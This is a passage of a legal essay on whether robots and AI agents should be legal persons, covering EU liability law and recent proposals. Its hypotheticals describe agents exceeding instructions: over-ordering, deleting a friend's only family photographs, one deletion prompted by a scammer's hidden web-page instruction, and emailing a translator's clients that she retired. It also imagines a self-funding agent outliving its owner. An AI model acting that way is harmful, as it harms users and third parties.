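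The owner of the refrigerator that orders champagne might give it a fund of 500 euros. If it orders 9,000 euros' worth, the merchant can claim only 500 euros. The error does not ruin the owner, and the merchant has no reason to feel cheated because he or she could have looked up the limit before shipping.

The arrangement suits contracts better than accidents, because a merchant can refuse to deal with a robot whose fund is too small, but a pedestrian does not choose which robot hits them. Pagallo nevertheless suggests a digital *peculium* for shared autonomous cars, as a counterpart to the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents. This *peculium* would have to be large enough to cover serious injuries or be backed by insurance.

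### Legal agents without legal personality

Pagallo uses the Roman example to support a broader distinction between legal persons and accountable agents. A legal person has rights and duties of its own. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations, often on somebody else's behalf, without necessarily being a person. His modern example is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without its own legal personality but still acted in law. The law can also treat a robot merely as a source of responsibility for others, as it does a defective product.

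He also mentions Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014 because it could identify good investments in treatments for age-related diseases. He thinks such a role may make sense without giving any robot citizenship, which Saudi Arabia gave to Sophia.

Pagallo thinks that both the Parliament and its critics confused these statuses. He recommends setting aside full legal personality for robots in the medium term, but taking new forms of accountability seriously in contract and liability law. He argues that legislators should test these forms first, as Japan has tested robots in special zones since 2003. He agrees with the signatories about electronic persons but accuses them of opposing any legal agency for robots on principle. That seems unfair, because in the letter they reject only legal personality for robots and do not discuss whether a program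 may conclude a contract for its owner.

His distinction between an accountable agent and an electronic person holds only if somebody else is liable for the agent's debts. In the champagne example, the refrigerator acts, its owner is bound, and the fund limits what the owner has to pay. If the refrigerator itself owed the 500 euros, it would have a duty of its own and would therefore be a legal person, if only in a very limited sense.

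### Could and should

The best case for the letter's conclusion was published a year earlier and contradicts some of the letter's reasoning. In a 2017 article that Pagallo discusses at length, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that the law could make a machine a person but should not. They regarded legal personality as a fiction that legislators may grant to almost anything when it serves the purposes of the legal system. It also comes in degrees, since different persons can have different rights and duties. On this account, the signatories were wrong to say that a robot's status "can't" derive from existing models, and the question is what would happen if it did.

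Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expected that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots would violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold the robots accountable. An electronic person could be legally required to pay but have no money. Courts can punish a human debtor in other ways, in some cases with prison, but such sanctions make little sense for a machine.

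They cited the International Tin Council as a warning. Several states had set up the council to try to control the world tin market. It ran up debts and became insolvent after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover their money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts were the council's own. The council was an unusual legal person, and the judges found no rule that would let them hold the member states liable.

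The usual remedy for this kind of abuse is to "pierce the veil", which means holding the people behind a legal person liable for its debts. Bryson and her co-authors replied that courts do this rarely and unpredictably even with ordinary companies, and that a robot acting on its own might have nobody behind it to hold liable. They also found no moral benefit that might justify the risks, because there was no general agreement that existing robots had moral rights, and nobody was obliged to build robots that would have them.

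The Tin Council shows what can go wrong with a new kind of legal person, but it does not show that failure is inevitable. A statute on electronic persons could make the manufacturer liable for any shortfall from the start, so courts would not need to disregard the robot's separate legal personality to reach the manufacturer. Pagallo accordingly treats whether both abuses can be prevented as an empirical question about how well legislators can design registries, insurance and funds. He is right that neither abuse follows from the concept of legal personality. But experiments in special zones may not settle the question, since a robot's fund can look adequate for years until a single serious accident empties it. As long as ordinary liability and insurance can compensate victims without this risk, those who want the new status should bear the burden of proof.

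Bertolini and Episcopo reject such a general exclusion. They agree that nothing about today's machines requires the law to treat them as persons. A robot may choose how to carry out a task, but humans set its goals, and it does not understand the moral significance of what it does. There may still be practical reasons to grant some machines a narrow legal personality, and Bertolini and Episcopo want legislators to decide this separately for each class of system. Their example is software that trades on financial markets. It could go into a register showing what it may do and whom it represents. But software could be registered this way and remain property, so the example does not show what personality would add. Keeping a program's assets separate would be a better reason, although a subsidiary might do that just as well.

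Their analysis offers very little support for electronic personhood as a means of compensation. A human or a company would have to fund the robot unless it earned its own money, and if it charged fees, its users would bear the cost. Legal personality would mainly cap liability, which an ordinary limit on damages could also do. In 2020, Bertolini advised the European Parliament to hold the party best able to control and manage the risk strictly liable, so that the victim has a single defendant to sue. Bertolini (2025), in a new study also called *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

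## Decisions after the letter, and AI agents that act for their users

The Commission never proposed a law on electronic persons. Two expert groups advised the Commission against the idea in 2019, the European Parliament abandoned it in 2020, and UNESCO's member states rejected it in 2021. Like Chatila, they all place responsibility on people and organisations. None of their texts is binding, so a later legislature can still decide otherwise.

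### From the expert groups to UNESCO

Chatila belonged to the first of the two groups, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. In June 2019 it gave the European Commission 33 recommendations on policy and investment, and it urged legislators not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from an organisation whose founders sat on the group, lists this among the most eye-catching points. The experts' one-sentence explanation was that legal personality would be inconsistent with human agency, accountability and responsibility, and would create a serious moral hazard. A moral hazard arises when people can take a risk and leave others to bear the consequences, so the second reason is much the same as Chatila's worry about a liability shield.

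Others had taken the passage's position two years earlier, so his membership does not show that he was responsible for it. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, had suggested it in April 2017, according to its *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?* *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, also rejected a special status for robots in 2017 and warned of the moral hazard. Catelijne Muller, who drafted that committee's opinion, later sat on the expert group with Chatila.

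The other group, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, dealt only with liability and gave much fuller reasons. It pointed out in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that an electronic person would need assets of its own, which would in effect cap what victims could recover.

The experts imagined a driverless car that was itself liable for accidents. If its assets and insurance did not cover the damage, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If they covered as much as existing law would, the car's legal personality would be a formality. This argument restates Nevejans's 2016 dilemma in terms of money, and is stronger because it holds even if a human manages the car's affairs.

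The experts also thought that the harm even fully autonomous machines cause generally comes from risks for which some existing person can be held responsible. Where it does not, they preferred new laws aimed at individuals to a new kind of legal person. They limited these views to liability and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board. They cited the open letter once, in a footnote, as evidence that the Parliament's proposal was controversial.

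On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament reversed its position on legal personality. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), says that legal personality is unnecessary because damage involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It concedes that it might be impossible to trace a particular accident to a particular human decision, but says the law can still make everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

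Members wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. For other systems, courts would presume the operator was at fault unless it could show it had taken due care. The documents listed at the start of the resolution include Nevejans's 2016 study and the reports of both expert groups, but not the open letter. Members evidently had her legal arguments in front of them, though the list does not show how much weight they gave them.

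UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI extended the same position beyond Europe. In it, UNESCO asks member states to make sure ultimate responsibility always lies with natural persons or existing legal entities, and not to give AI systems legal personality. People may choose to let a system act for them, but that choice remains theirs. UNESCO leaves each state to decide who should compensate whom.

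### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has instead made it easier to sue manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market before then.

The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. According to its recitals, or explanatory preamble, this includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and the provider of such a system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product.

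That limits a defence that worried the Parliament in 2017, that a robot had no defect when it left the factory. A manufacturer can still use this defence in general, but not if the defect comes from software or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause is still within its control. The maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog would have trouble escaping liability if it could still send the dog updates.

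The new rules on proof would help the gardener injured by a robot lawnmower, who could not recover enough to cover the cost of an expert. She still has the burden of proof, but once she has made her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence. If it does not, the court will presume that the lawnmower was defective. The court will also presume a defect if the lawnmower obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and she may then still need an expert.

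A small part of the responsibility gap remains. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product. The liability experts had wanted to remove this defence for emerging digital technologies. The directive keeps it, but member states may set it aside under certain conditions.

The directive also gives victims some protection against the liability shield that Chatila feared. Neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If France made care robots legal persons and allowed injured patients to claim only against the robot, that restriction would break EU law for injuries the directive covers. An electronic person could still be liable as well, but it could not replace a manufacturer that the directive makes liable.

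*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a reply to the Parliament's 2020 resolutions, argues that such a debtor would help victims, who could claim against one identifiable local entity instead of a developer, a deployer and a user who may be on different continents and hide behind complicated contracts. This is a real problem, but the directive offers another solution. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and failing both, against the company that stores and ships the product. The reply also concedes that legal personality might help companies deflect liability, perhaps for self-driving cars, and suggests ruling it out there, although cars are among the machines for which victims most need a reliable source of compensation.

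### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves uncovered

The revised directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, except for property used only for work and data used professionally. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any injury or damage to property. It also does not make someone liable merely for using a defective product.

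For these cases, the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the claimant's burden of proof and let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the Parliament's committee on the internal market considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

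The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments. Shortly before, the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in trouble. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Each country's own law therefore governs claims that depend on fault, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains to its clients.

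The loss of the proposal has a limited effect, since it would have helped people prove fault but still required them to prove it. However, its loss leaves a gap in the law that matters for software agents, which are more likely to cause financial losses than physical injury.

### An agent with access to its user's accounts

OpenAI offers agent features to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Such agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Chatila's argument about the chain of responsibility concerned aircraft and robots, so applying it to these agents is an inference from his view.

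Suppose a user in Lyon asks her agent to order 40 engraved glasses. The agent orders 400 and spends 2,400 euros instead of 240. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not an order for personalised goods. The shop did nothing wrong and received the order through the user's own account, so a court would probably hold her to it. Under Chatila's view, the agent is a tool, so it is clear that the user must pay the shop.

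It is harder to say whether she can recover the extra 2,160 euros from the developer. Product liability law does not cover her loss, because it is purely economic. She has a contract with the developer, and EU consumer law gives her remedies if a digital service does not perform as agreed. But a discount on a $20 subscription would cover little of the loss, and whether she can claim damages depends on national law. If a retailer had offered her the agent under its own brand, her contract would be with the retailer, which might in turn blame the company that built the underlying model.

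She would have a good case against one of them if a log showed that she had typed "40". If she had written "enough glasses for the wedding", she might have to bear the loss herself. A court could use Chatila's chain to find the right people to ask, but not to decide how to interpret a vague instruction.

A spending limit of 300 euros on the card she connected would have stopped the order. It would serve much the same purpose as Pagallo's digital *peculium*, and she can set one without a change in the law.

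Third parties are in a different position, because they never agreed to deal with the agent. Suppose the user asks it to tidy up her files, and it deletes a shared folder with the only copies of a friend's family photographs. These are private data, so the friend can claim against the developer under the revised directive without proving carelessness. A court may well find the malfunction obvious enough to presume a defect. If a scammer's hidden instruction on a web page made a defective agent delete the folder, the scammer's part would not reduce what the developer owed the friend. The amount is uncertain, though, because family photographs have little market value and compensation for distress depends on national law.

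If the agent was available in the EU before 9 December 2026, the friend may have to rely on the 1985 directive, under which it was unclear whether software was a product. A court might have to decide whether a later version of the agent is a new product.

Now suppose the agent, while clearing the user's inbox, tells a freelance translator's clients that she has retired, and she loses 5,000 euros of work. The revised directive does not cover her loss, because this too is pure economic loss, so she will probably have to prove that somebody was at fault. The user will say that she gave an ordinary instruction and could not have foreseen the message. The developer will say that the user connected her email account and let the agent send messages without checking them. The records that might show who was at fault are probably on the developer's servers. Even the withdrawn directive would have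 helped the translator only partly, because it reserved disclosure orders for high-risk systems, and an email agent would probably not have been one.

In this case Chatila's chain includes two possible defendants but no rule for choosing between them. The liability experts suggested in 2019 that someone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. Under that rule, a company whose agent sent the message would have to compensate the translator if it would have to do so for the same message from an employee. The rule is less helpful against a private user, who may never have employed anyone, and the law on liability for helpers differs between countries.

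The experts' stronger remedy was to make the operator with more control over the risk strictly liable. For an agent that runs on its developer's servers and receives constant updates, that operator would often be the developer. But the experts meant this remedy mainly for vehicles, drones and other machines that move about in public, and they noted that strict liability typically does not cover pure economic loss. The Parliament's 2020 plan to presume the operator's fault might have helped the translator more, but it never became law.

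Even if she wins, she may not get her money. A private user may not have 5,000 euros or insurance that covers what the software does. OpenAI could easily pay, but would only have to if a court found it liable. Legislators could make the provider and the user jointly liable and let them divide the cost afterwards, or require the provider to carry insurance. Both options would follow Chatila's principle that people and organisations are responsible for the machine, but either would require legislation.

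### Arguments for and against personhood in 2025 and 2026

The glasses, the photographs and the translator's lost work all involve an identifiable user and company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and his co-authors consider an agent that may have neither. They imagine an AI that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers, runs for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They suggest giving such an agent a form of legal personhood, by analogy with maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself when its owner is out of reach.

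This is a better challenge to Chatila than anything in the 2017 resolution, because everyone in the chain may be dead or unknown. But the analogy supports a narrower conclusion. A claim against a ship is valuable because a court can seize the ship and sell it. A court could likewise freeze an ownerless agent's account and pay victims from it, and legislators could authorise this without making the agent a person. Personhood would not add money to an empty account. A company usually rents the agent its servers, and the law could require that company to identify its customer or shut the agent down.

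Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems legal rights to help prevent conflict between people and future AI systems. They think very capable systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could make contracts, own property and sue. Chatila's remarks on liability do not answer this argument, because it does not concern compensation for accident victims. His insistence that a machine is an object does conflict with it, but he would need to explain why the law should treat machines as objects even if doing so made people less safe.

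The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has been more cautious. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, its discussion paper described legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option that people will increasingly consider if the technology advances quickly. The Commission said it was not clear that any existing system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

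On the other side, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues that legal systems could give AI systems personality but should not do so for now. Bryson and her co-authors took a similar position in 2017. *Operational Agency* objects that personhood is an "opaque" legal fiction and proposes a "permeable" one through which courts could still trace the culpability of the people behind the system. This distinction matters for Chatila's worry that personhood would shield manufacturers, since a status that let claims through to them would not do so.

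The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. Both laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were thinking about more than who pays for damage by machines. Such a ban prevents manufacturers from shifting their liability to an electronic person, but the translator who lost clients would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.
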